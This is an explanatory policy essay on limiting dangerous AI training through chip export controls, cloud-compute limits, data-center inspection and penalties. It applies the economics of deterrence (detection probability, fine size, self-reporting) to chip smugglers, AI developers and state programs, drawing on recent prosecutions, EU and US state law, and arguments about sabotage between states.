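# Combining Chip Controls, Inspection and Penalties to Limit Dangerous AI Training

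## What the controls are meant to stop, and the tools available

Compute controls limit who can train advanced AI systems and how large those systems can be. They apply to compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, and to AI chips, the data-center processors that supply it. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. Researchers, politicians and some heads of AI companies now propose adding checks on people who rent compute, inspections of data centers, and international agreements that would bind developers in every country.

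### Training runs and their size

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In a training run, chips feed data through the network, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over a vast amount of text. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Claude's developer Anthropic, describes two stages of training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining teaches a network to predict text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving science problems, writing working code and behaving as a good assistant would.

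A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or addition, on numbers with fractional parts. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare this total to the distance a car has covered. A chip's speed, in FLOP per second, corresponds to the car's speed.

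US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so it performs about 1,000 trillion (10^15) operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take one H100 about 3,200 years at full speed, or 25,000 H100s about three months at half speed. Analysts convert other chips to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* counts the roughly 800,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips) that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 as 2 million H100-equivalents.

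Governments care about the size of training runs because larger runs have generally produced more capable models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months for 13 years, growing 350 million-fold. Compute per dollar doubled only every two years or more, so most of the growth came from developers spending more, which they did because the models kept improving. According to scaling laws, a model's loss (its error at predicting the next word) falls roughly in proportion to C^−α, where C is compute and α is a small positive constant. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by about the same fraction. Scaling laws are much worse at predicting when a model will gain a particular skill, such as designing a pathogen. Some skills have seemed to appear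 suddenly, though researchers dispute how much of this is due to the way they score the tests.

Sastry and colleagues argue for acting on training, even though the harm comes from use, because a finished model is very hard to contain. A few dozen chips can run a copy, thieves can steal the weights, and anyone who has the weights can post them online. During training, the developer still needs thousands of chips at once.

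### What counts as dangerous training

Proponents of controls fear different things. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, warns of models that help people mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and of developers losing control of a model. He also wants a speed limit on full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. The danger of self-improvement lies partly in what a developer does with a model after training it. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", a broader category that is harder to test for.

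Lawmakers have mostly fallen back on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the main ones. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

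Pistillo and colleagues defend the threshold as a filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. It is practical because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. But a fixed threshold covers more models each year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold can also miss capable models, because the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article.

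The alternatives also have problems. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Kaplan replied that loss leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. The same Chinese report gives an example from OpenAI's models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on Anthropic's index of general capability (137 against 149), so a limit on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first.

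Regulators could instead test a model's abilities directly, but the results depend on how the tester sets up the test. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, showed in 2026 that raising the amount of compute an AI agent may use on a task changes its measured ability. Amodei would let a qualified agency set capability thresholds, but he proposes no values, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes. There is no agreed test. An authority that enforces a compute limit will stop some harmless runs and miss some dangerous ones even if nobody cheats.

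### Why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute a practical point of control, and they rate it against the other things that go into a model and against the finished model itself:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
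| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is detectable because large training runs need large buildings and a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But an owner can still hide a data center underground or inside another industrial building, and satellite pictures of a known site do not show whether its chips are training an AI model or doing ordinary business computing.

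Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two users cannot use the same computing time. Published algorithms are different because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute can be measured mostly by counting chips and reading their specifications, but it is harder to establish what a developer did with those chips. Ansari points out that existing and past threshold rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that no government has an independent technical means of checking those figures.

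Export controls depend most on the concentration of the chip supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make most of the world's advanced chips, and it had about 90 percent of leading-edge contract manufacturing in 2020. Nvidia designed more than 90 percent of data-center graphics processors in the early 2020s. New entrants cannot quickly replace any of these firms, least of all ASML, whose EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A government with influence over all three could therefore apply controls to nearly every advanced AI chip.

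Those market shares are several years old, and chip design has become less concentrated since. Broadcom's TPU shipments now make it a second very large source. China has its own supplier, Huawei, though Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Ansari argues that the period when concentration makes hardware controls workable is getting shorter.

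### The four tools

Export controls prohibit sellers from shipping AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to certain countries or buyers without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the US controls. The main way around them is diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold chip to a buyer or country that may not have it.

Limits on rented compute apply to cloud providers, the companies that sell time on their chips over the internet. A provider may have to check who its customers are, report large jobs, or refuse them. Without such limits, a buyer who cannot import chips can often rent them abroad.

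Inspection means that an authority checks how many chips a data center holds and what they are doing, by sending people or by reading instruments. It works best on declared compute, which is compute the owner has reported to the authority. The authority must find undeclared compute before it can inspect it.

Penalties are the fines, prison terms, seizures and, between states, sanctions that follow when an authority catches a violation.

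These tools prevent violations in two ways. Deterrence makes the expected penalty for an act outweigh its expected gain, while incapacitation removes the ability to commit the act. For example, a transport authority that wants truck drivers to keep below 90 kilometers an hour can deter speeding by putting up cameras and fining the drivers caught on them, and most drivers will slow down. It can also incapacitate drivers by requiring a speed limiter in every truck, which stops the engine from pushing the truck past 90. The limiter works even on a driver who would ignore the fines, but it also holds back a careful driver who needs a burst of speed to overtake safely, and it has no effect on a truck that lacks one.

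Export controls and limits on rented compute are access controls, meaning rules or devices that keep an actor from obtaining or using compute whether or not that actor has broken any rule. Penalties work mainly by deterring violations, although seizing a violator's chips also makes further violations harder. Inspection does little on its own and mainly raises the detection probability, p, which is the chance that the authority finds a given violation. Engineers can also build reporting or limiting functions into a chip, its firmware or its server, and these hardware-enabled mechanisms can support any of the four tools.

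### Two aims that are easy to confuse

The United States adopted its chip controls to slow the technological progress of rival states, especially their militaries. The rule of October 7, 2022 barred companies from selling Chinese organizations the chips most relevant to AI and restricted equipment for making them. It did not limit what American developers could train.

Proposed international agreements aim instead to stop dangerous training by anyone, including domestic firms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* outlines one such system: developers notify their own government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and compute providers confirm the notice before granting access to enough chips to train it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the United States to pause AI research at home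 and then negotiate a slowdown with China.

A tool may serve one of these aims but not the other. Export controls would not prevent a reckless training run in California, and a license requirement for American developers would not prevent one in Shenzhen. Many people want both. Amodei combines rules for American laboratories with continued chip controls on China. Lifland thinks this is not enough, because making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lead at six to seven months and predicts that limits on American laboratories would use up some of it, but probably not all.

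The aims can also conflict. Export controls give China a stronger reason to build its own separate chip industry, which would remove the chokepoints that a later agreement might depend on. Defenders of the controls answer that China was already seeking self-sufficiency in chips before 2022.

They also differ in how much leakage they can tolerate. If smugglers delivered 25,000 H100s to a forbidden buyer, the shipment would equal little more than 1 percent of the compute that Broadcom shipped in one quarter of 2026. It would barely alter the balance between countries, but it would be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months. Export controls can count as a success if they keep a rival some months behind, but an agreement that one dangerous run would defeat needs much tighter enforcement.

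### Three kinds of actor

How well a tool works depends on whom it targets. Ansari sorts adversaries into commercial, non-state and nation-state actors. For enforcement, it also matters whether a penalty can reach them, and on that basis it is useful to distinguish three kinds of actor.

A solvent firm has revenue, property and staff that courts can reach. It can pay a large fine, has a lot to lose, and probably keeps records that inspectors can read. It can evade controls mainly in less visible ways, such as underreporting a training run or splitting it among several cloud providers.

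A thinly capitalized shell company is a business with a legal identity and almost nothing else. Its owners may have set it up only to buy or rent chips. If it has $1 million in the bank, a $100 million fine costs it only that $1 million, and its owners can close it and register another.

A state program is one that a government runs or protects. Foreign courts cannot fine it in any ordinary way, that government's police will not raid it, and it may have the means to hide a data center or supply one with domestic chips. Other governments can respond with sanctions or by withholding chips and equipment.

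The kinds can overlap in a single transaction. If a state program buys chips through a shell company, the fine falls on the shell and the state keeps the chips.

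## Penalties and the probability of being caught

A penalty changes an actor's behavior only if the actor has something to lose and thinks the authority may find out about a violation. The economist Gary Becker analyzed this mathematically in a 1968 article on crime, building on the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's 1789 analysis. Several hundred articles have followed, which Polinsky and Shavell (2008) survey in *law, public enforcement of*, an entry in a dictionary of economics.

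### Becker's argument

Suppose an actor would gain an amount b from a forbidden act. The authority discovers the act with probability p and then collects a fine F, but the actor keeps the gain. On average, the actor gains b − pF. A risk-neutral actor, who cares only about the average outcome, will comply when pF is at least b. The authority therefore needs a detection probability of at least b/F.

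Suppose an exporter would make $10 million by shipping chips without a license. To deter this with a $50 million fine, the authority must catch at least one shipment in five. With a $500 million fine, one in fifty is enough. Detection is expensive because it takes investigators and inspectors, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another. Becker concluded that an authority should raise the fine and spend less on detection, which would keep the deterrent as strong and save most of the enforcement budget. If nothing else mattered, the best policy would be the largest fine the violator could pay, with just enough detection to deter violations.

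When the authority cannot change p, the best fine is instead h/p, where h is the harm done by the act. If an illegal shipment does $10 million of harm and the authority catches a quarter of shipments, the fine should be $40 million. The exporter then pays $10 million per shipment on average, and ships only if the gain is larger than the harm. *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1990) adds the cost of imposing the fine. In its example, a polluter does $10,000 of harm, the authority catches half of all polluters, and each fine costs $3,000 to impose. The best fine is $23,000, which is twice the harm plus $3,000. The cost of monitoring does not affect the fine, because the authority pays it whether or not a given firm pollutes.

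A fine of h/p, the harm divided by the probability of being caught, works as a price. A polluter that saves more than the harm it causes should pollute and pay, and society is better off. Most supporters of limits on dangerous training do not see it this way, because they doubt that any developer's profit could make up for a catastrophe. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) note in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that if society gives no weight to the violator's gains, it will want heavier penalties and more detection, perhaps enough to deter everyone. Deterring everyone takes a fine of at least b/p, where b is the violator's gain, so the authority has to estimate that gain. This is hard for a training run because even the developer may not know what the model will be worth.

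### Why the largest fine is often not the best one

Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons to set penalties below the maximum. The best known is risk aversion. A risk-averse person suffers more from a small chance of ruin than from a sure loss of the same average size, so rare, enormous fines impose extra suffering on risk-averse people who break the rule. This matters for taxpayers and drivers but seems to matter much less for AI developers, because their shareholders can spread the risk and a government trying to prevent a dangerous run will not worry much about the anxiety of the people running it.

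Marginal deterrence is the incentive to commit a smaller violation instead of a larger one. If a training run slightly above a compute threshold brings the same ruinous fine as a run 100 times larger, the fine gives a developer that has already crossed the threshold no reason to stop. The penalty should therefore rise with the size of the run, perhaps as a charge for each additional FLOP. But fines for small violations may then have to be too low to deter those violations.

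An inspector who visits a data center to check its chips may find anything from a minor reporting error to an enormous secret training run. Both are equally likely to be detected, so fines should be proportional to the harm, and only the worst violations should bring the maximum.

Larger fines also give violators more reason to avoid detection. A developer facing a $5 billion fine could justify spending tens of millions of dollars to split a run among cloud providers and fake its records. If p falls faster than F rises, a heavier fine deters less. Larger fines are also more expensive to collect, because violators fight harder to avoid paying and may move their assets out of reach. Finally, people may see a huge fine for a modest offense as unfair. An authority that respects this view has to set a lower fine and may need to catch more violators to compensate.

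Polinsky and Shavell also show that the best detection probability leaves some violations undeterred, but this result does not carry over well to AI. If the expected fine equaled the harm, the last few people it deterred would be those whose gains almost matched the harm they would do. Letting them go ahead does society little net harm and saves enforcement money. But a catastrophic training run may do harm far beyond any fine the developer could pay, which leaves the expected fine much too low. Extra detection would then deter only people whose gains are small compared with the harm.

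### When detection also stops the run

In Becker's basic model, violators keep their gain even when caught. But if the authority detects a training run in time, it can shut the run down, and the developer never gets the model. The developer then gains b if undetected and loses F if caught, so its expected payoff is (1 − p)b − pF, where p is the probability of detection. It complies when this payoff is zero or less, which happens when p is at least b/(b + F), the deterrence threshold.

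The three cases below are invented. Their gains and penalties are round numbers chosen to show how the threshold changes, not estimates for any real firm or government.

| Invented case | Gain b | Penalty F | Threshold if the actor keeps the gain | Threshold if detection stops the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent firm | $1 billion | $5 billion | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Shell company | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | None is high enough | 0.91 |
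| State program | $100 billion | $20 billion | None is high enough | 0.83 |

Stopping the run makes little difference to the solvent firm, which already has a lot to lose. If the run continues, even certain detection would not deter the shell company or the state program, because they could pay the penalty and still come out ahead. Stopping it lets detection deter them in principle, but the authority must catch about nine in ten shell companies, or five in six state programs.

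How much a heavier penalty helps the authority depends on the violator. Doubling the firm's penalty to $10 billion cuts its threshold from 0.17 to 0.09. Doubling the state's penalty to $40 billion cuts its threshold only from 0.83 to 0.71. The authority cannot raise the shell company's penalty if $100 million is all the company has.

Detection deters less when it comes late. Suppose that when the authority finds the run, the actor still keeps a fraction r of the gain, for instance because it has already copied a partly trained model. The threshold becomes b/((1 − r)b + F). If the firm keeps half its gain, its threshold rises only to 0.18. But no detection probability can deter the state program if it expects to keep more than a fifth of its gain, or the shell company if it expects to keep more than a tenth. An inspection after training has finished therefore does very little to deter these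 two actors.

If the authority stops a run, the money the actor has already spent on it also counts as part of the penalty. If the shell company's backers had put $200 million into rented compute, they would lose that money as well as paying the fine, and the threshold would fall from 0.91 to 0.77. An authority can increase such losses by seizing chips.

### Where the formula fails

The shell company's threshold is high because bankruptcy caps the fine at whatever the company owns. This is a real problem in chip cases. In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) quotes the local US attorney as saying that Hao Global, a Texas company whose owner pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia chips, had "virtually no assets or resources".

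Polinsky and Shavell suggest two remedies. If the shell is acting for somebody richer, the authority should fine that backer for whatever the shell cannot pay. The authority can also imprison the people who run the shell, though Polinsky and Shavell would normally use prison only after fines have exhausted the offender's wealth, since prisons cost the public money. Prison has a limited effect on people who care much more about the next few years than about later ones. To them, a 20-year sentence is much less than twice as bad as a 10-year sentence, so doubling the sentence does not let the authority halve its detection effort. Neither remedy works against a backer or manager who stays in a country that will not hand them over.

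If a developer has released a model that helps people build biological weapons, a fine will not bring back the copies, and after a large enough disaster the developer may be insolvent. Polinsky and Shavell distinguish penalties for acts from penalties for harm. A government can punish a company for storing chemicals in a weak tank, or wait and punish it for the spill. The penalty for the weak tank can be smaller, because the expected harm is smaller than the harm from an actual spill, so the company is more likely to be able to pay it. Punishing a developer for a prohibited training run is likewise a penalty for the act.

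An actor also responds to what it believes the probability of detection is, which may be far from the true probability. If an authority doubles its inspectors but potential violators don't hear about it, their behavior won't change. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the delay before violators notice makes extra enforcement less worthwhile. Conversely, a few well-publicized arrests may convince smugglers that the authority catches more of them than it does.

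False accusations weaken deterrence because they reduce the benefit of following the rule. Suppose the authority investigates guilty and innocent actors equally often, wrongly clears a share εA of the guilty actors it investigates, and wrongly punishes a share εC of the innocent ones. Breaking the rule then raises an actor's expected fine by only (1 − εA − εC)pF. If εA is 20 percent and εC is 10 percent, the fine loses 30 percent of its deterrent effect, and the threshold for a solvent firm that keeps its gain rises from 0.20 to 0.29.

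Mistaken punishment also discourages lawful activity. A cloud provider that fears a billion-dollar fine for misjudging a customer may refuse researchers with unusual computing jobs. Becker's recommendation of heavy fines and few inspections is especially risky here because an authority with few inspectors knows little about what each data center is doing and may accuse the wrong one.

### Lower penalties for self-reporting

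An authority can save some of the cost of detection by offering violators who report themselves a fine slightly below the expected fine for keeping quiet. A solvent firm that has committed a violation and faces a 20 percent chance of a $5 billion fine expects to pay $1 billion. An offer of $950 million for reporting would attract the firm if it is risk-neutral. The offer would hardly weaken deterrence, because a firm considering a violation would still expect to pay nearly $1 billion.

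The authority then does not have to find that violator or prove the case. It also hears about the problem sooner, which helps if a model's weights have leaked or a customer has sent chips somewhere they should not be. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of an oil spill, where early notice makes the oil easier to contain.

The offer works less well in the middle of a forbidden run. A developer that reports itself then gives up the whole gain and still pays the reduced fine. It would do so only if it now thinks that p is above its deterrence threshold, and it would have had no reason to start if it had thought so at the outset. So self-reporting is most useful for violations that a firm discovers by accident, such as when an exporter learns that a distributor lied about the buyer, and for developers who have learned since starting that the authority is better at finding runs than they thought.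 The offer does not attract a shell company with no assets, whose expected fine is already close to zero.

US agencies reduce penalties for violators who come forward. The Treasury Department's sanctions rules, as described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export and Sanctions Penalties Increased*, set the base penalty for an egregious violation at the statutory maximum, or half of that if the violator discloses it voluntarily. BIS also gives credit for voluntary disclosure. On money alone, a 50 percent discount attracts only violators who think they have at least an even chance of being caught. If the real chance is one in ten, the discount would have to exceed 90 percent. In practice, firms may also report to avoid criminal charges or bad publicity, so a smaller discount could be enough.

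### Penalties for breaking US export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the maximum penalties on its *Penalties* page. A criminal violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Without going to a criminal court, BIS can also impose a fine of up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The $374,474 limit normally rises with inflation each year, but in August 2026 the table in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, still had the 2025 amount.

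For chips, twice the transaction value is nearly always the larger number. Under Becker's formula, a fine of that size deters a seller whose profit is 20 percent of the sale price only if the seller expects to be caught at least 10 percent of the time. A smuggler whose profit is half the sale price would have to expect to be caught at least 25 percent of the time. These rates are modest, but they are enough only if the seller can pay the fine.

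But the fine grows with the price of the chips, not with what the buyer can train on them. At $30,000 each, 25,000 H100s cost $750 million, so the largest civil fine for selling them illegally is $1.5 billion. If the seller thinks there is a 30 percent chance of paying it, the buyer could cover the expected fine by paying an extra $450 million. That would be a small expense for a state program that expects $100 billion from the model. Polinsky and Shavell argue more generally that it does not matter which of two parties the authority fines if they can divide the cost in their contract.

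Actual fines are usually lower than the maximum. The largest recent fine was against Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment. In February 2026 it agreed to pay $252 million, exactly twice the value of the transactions, for illegal exports to a company on the Entity List, the US government's list of restricted foreign buyers. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* calls this uncommon, because BIS settles most cases for less. The penalty was about 1 percent of the company's annual revenue of about $28 billion.

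BIS ranks this penalty as the second-largest it has imposed acting alone. The largest was the $300 million that the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for sales to Huawei. The Chinese telecoms company ZTE paid more in 2018, but in a case that BIS had first settled together with the Justice and Treasury Departments. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, paid $95 million in 2025, and the engineering firm Exyte paid $1.5 million.

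David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that the law's financial penalties are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors", according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026). He contrasted them with the law on military exports, which allows penalties of up to $1.2 million per violation. Raising the per-violation amount would make little difference to large chip sales, where penalties can already reach twice the transaction value. Raising that multiple or detecting more violations would make more difference.

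His office had $87 million to spend in the 2025 fiscal year, and its cases produced $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. Together these come to more than three times the office's budget, but they are a poor measure of deterrence, because an agency that deterred every violation would collect nothing.

BIS can also take away a company's export privileges. A court conviction can lead to a ban of up to 10 years, and BIS can issue a temporary order without a hearing to stop an imminent violation. Other companies then break the law if they take part in an export involving the banned company. A ban can hurt a hardware firm more than a fine. When BIS cut ZTE off from American parts in April 2018, ZTE announced within weeks that it had stopped its main operations. President Trump intervened after talking to China's president, Xi Jinping, and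 BIS lifted the ban in July in return for $1 billion and other conditions.

### Prosecutions in chip cases

Criminal charges reach the people behind a shell company, who are not affected by a fine on the company. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department on November 17, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants under the Trump administration in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. The two departments also claimed an eighteen-fold increase in export penalties compared with the Biden administration. They gave no totals, and one settlement as large as that of Applied Materials can greatly change such a figure.

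The largest case concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro. In March 2026, prosecutors announced charges against Wally Liaw, Steven Chang and Willy Sun, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Dennis puts the value of the servers that allegedly reached China at $510 million. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Sun has pleaded guilty, Liaw, a co-founder of the company, has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive.

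In October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a California technology company, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers. He faces up to 20 years in prison for breaking export law, 20 for money laundering and 10 for smuggling, according to Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*. Three other men allegedly ordered $170 million worth of servers in the name of a Thai company and tried to send chips from the order to China, according to Townhall's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged in $170M Scheme* (2026). Prosecutors have also charged four people in Florida, two in Los Angeles and several connected with Hao Global, which exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

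Few of these cases have reached sentencing. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China, according to Law360's *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (2026). Sentences in other export cases have been longer but still far below the maximum. A man who tried to export aircraft to Russia received 41 months, and two men who conspired to send weapons to South Sudan received 46 and 41 months.

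The difference between the maximum and the usual sentence greatly affects the formula's result. Suppose a broker would make $5 million from a shipment, forfeit it if convicted, and give up $1 million to avoid each year in prison. A 20 percent chance of conviction would deter him if he expected a 20-year sentence, but the chance would have to be 83 percent if he expected one year. Plea bargains widen the gap between maximum and usual sentences, since defendants accept them only if they expect a worse outcome at trial.

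A violator who is caught may also escape punishment. In the 1990 paper, Polinsky and Shavell multiply p by a second probability, q, that an investigation ends in a penalty. For example, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, for possible diversion in 2024. Its agents inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive in June 2025, but the criminal investigation was still going on in November 2026. Sun's sentencing is set for September 2027, more than three years after the alleged scheme began. Smugglers who discount the future may care little about a sentence that far away.

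No one can calculate p from the record of prosecutions, because it includes only the violators the authorities caught. If the 17 defendants are most of the smugglers, the controls are working well, but if they are a twentieth, the formula suggests that current penalties are much too low.

### Fines on AI developers

Export penalties apply to people who sell or ship chips. A developer that buys its chips legally is subject to different laws, which mostly punish failures to report or to manage risk.

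The European Union's AI Act has the largest fines. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power took effect in August 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a violation can occur before training ends. But the Act does not forbid the training run, and it largely exempts research and development on models that have not reached the market.

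American state laws have much smaller fines. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that fail to publish or follow a safety framework, fail to report serious incidents or make false statements about risk. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law limits how much compute a developer may use.

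A developer saves perhaps a few million dollars by skipping a report, so a fine of similar size can be enough to deter this if regulators usually notice. These fines could not enforce a limit on training, however. If a state applied a $1 million fine to a forbidden run worth $1 billion, and the authority could also stop the run, the deterrence threshold would be 0.999. A fine of 3 percent of revenue would be $1.2 billion for a developer with $40 billion in revenue, which would lower the threshold to 0.45.

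As of late 2026, neither the EU nor these states penalize a developer simply for training a model above a certain size. A government that adopted a limit would have to write a new penalty for it, and the three invented cases suggest setting that penalty as a share of the developer's revenue and adding the power to stop the training run.

### Penalties against states

Besides withholding chips and equipment, one government can punish another with tariffs, bans on its exports, frozen assets or sanctions on the firms and officials involved. These measures can be expensive for the target, but they require a decision to act, often by several governments together, and the target knows how hard that decision is.

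When an inspector finds a forbidden run at home, a court can order the developer to stop, but a state that finds a run in another state has to force or persuade that state to end it. Let q be the chance that discovery leads both to the end of the run and to the $20 billion penalty. The hypothetical state program then complies only if the probability of being caught, p, multiplied by q is at least 0.83. If there is a 50% chance that other governments will follow through, even certain detection would not deter the program.

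Governments have reason to doubt one another's trade threats. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent. China raised its own tariffs and began requiring export licenses for several rare-earth metals that American manufacturers need. Both sides lowered most of the new tariffs within about five weeks. Seven years earlier, the United States had dropped a penalty against ZTE after the two countries' presidents spoke, even though the penalty was working.

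Threatening to withhold chips has another weakness when the target is China, because the United States has already withheld its best chips since 2022. It could offer to relax the controls if China complied with an agreement on training, and losing access to the chips again would then be the penalty for cheating. This would work only as long as China wanted the chips, and Huawei's progress makes China want them less.

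Some strategists propose threatening data centers directly. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states already have the means to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI, from covert cyberattacks up to physical strikes. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Such an attack removes the gain in the formula as well as imposing a penalty, so the threat of one can deter an actor that would pay any fine. Supporters add that big data centers are hard to move or defend, and that a state might carry out the threat if it believed a rival was about to gain a permanent advantage.

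Critics doubt that the threat is believable. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would recognize at once, but it is unclear when an AI project becomes intolerable, and progress can come from better algorithms that satellites would not detect. A state would have to risk war, possibly with a nuclear power, over an uncertain estimate of what a model might do. The target can also test the threat in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

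An attack may also fail to stop the program for long. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq moved its nuclear weapons work to secret sites and expanded it. A government that expected strikes on its data centers would have the same reason to build the next ones underground, where inspectors would find it harder to count the chips.

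## Preventing an act compared with punishing it

A government can make a violation impossible, punish it once it has happened, or wait to act until it has done damage. Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classified methods of enforcement partly by this timing. He explained the reasons for choosing one time over another more fully in a later book chapter, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003).

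### Before the act, after the act or after the harm

Shavell's example of preventing an act is a fence around a reservoir, which keeps out anyone who might pollute the water. Refusing a nuclear power plant an operating license also prevents the act. After the act but before any harm, an inspector can fine a hotel for having no sprinklers, even if the hotel never has a fire. After the harm, the victims of a fire can sue.

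A government can prevent a training run by keeping the developer from buying or renting enough chips. It can instead fine the developer for crossing a compute threshold, whatever the model turns out to do, or make the developer pay once somebody has used its model to cause harm, such as shutting down a hospital network. The choice affects how closely the government must watch developers. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, a state that wants to halt, slow or steer development must be able to monitor training within its borders. A government that relies mainly on legal liability may not need to.

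Shavell's first criterion is how much an authority knows about the danger of an act compared with the people committing it. The less it knows relative to them, the later it should intervene. If officials cannot judge how dangerous an exposed electric wire is, an injury will give them evidence. A developer knows its data, methods and plans much better than a regulator does, which is a reason to wait. But the developer may not know the danger either, since it often cannot predict a model's abilities before training it, and waiting for harm to provide evidence could allow a catastrophe.

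When safety regulators have poor information, they limit their rules to things they can judge with some confidence and check easily. They require hotels to have sprinklers, but they rarely regulate how much wood a hotel keeps in its basement. A compute threshold is also easy to check, because inspectors can count chips, but it is a much rougher measure of danger.

The next criterion is whether the violator can pay. As with the weak chemical tank, a penalty for the act can be smaller than a penalty for the harm, and for a training run it could be far smaller. A run might bring a developer $1 billion and have a 1 percent chance of doing $5 trillion of damage. The threat of a lawsuit over the damage would deter the developer only if it had at least $100 billion to lose, and few companies have that much. A fine for the run itself would need to be only $1 billion if the developer were certain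 to pay it. If the chance of disaster were one in a thousand, the lawsuit would deter only a developer with at least $1 trillion to lose, but the fine could stay the same.

The size of the harm also matters. Shavell suggests that governments inspect movie theaters and nuclear plants because one accident could do more damage than the owner could pay for. Victims may also be unable to prove who harmed them, as with cancers that appear years after a radiation leak. People who lose money in a cyberattack may likewise never learn which model the attackers used. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) notes that research on AI liability has largely ignored catastrophes. It also cites several studies that found developers can avoid harm most cheaply, which is a good reason to make them liable for losses they can afford.

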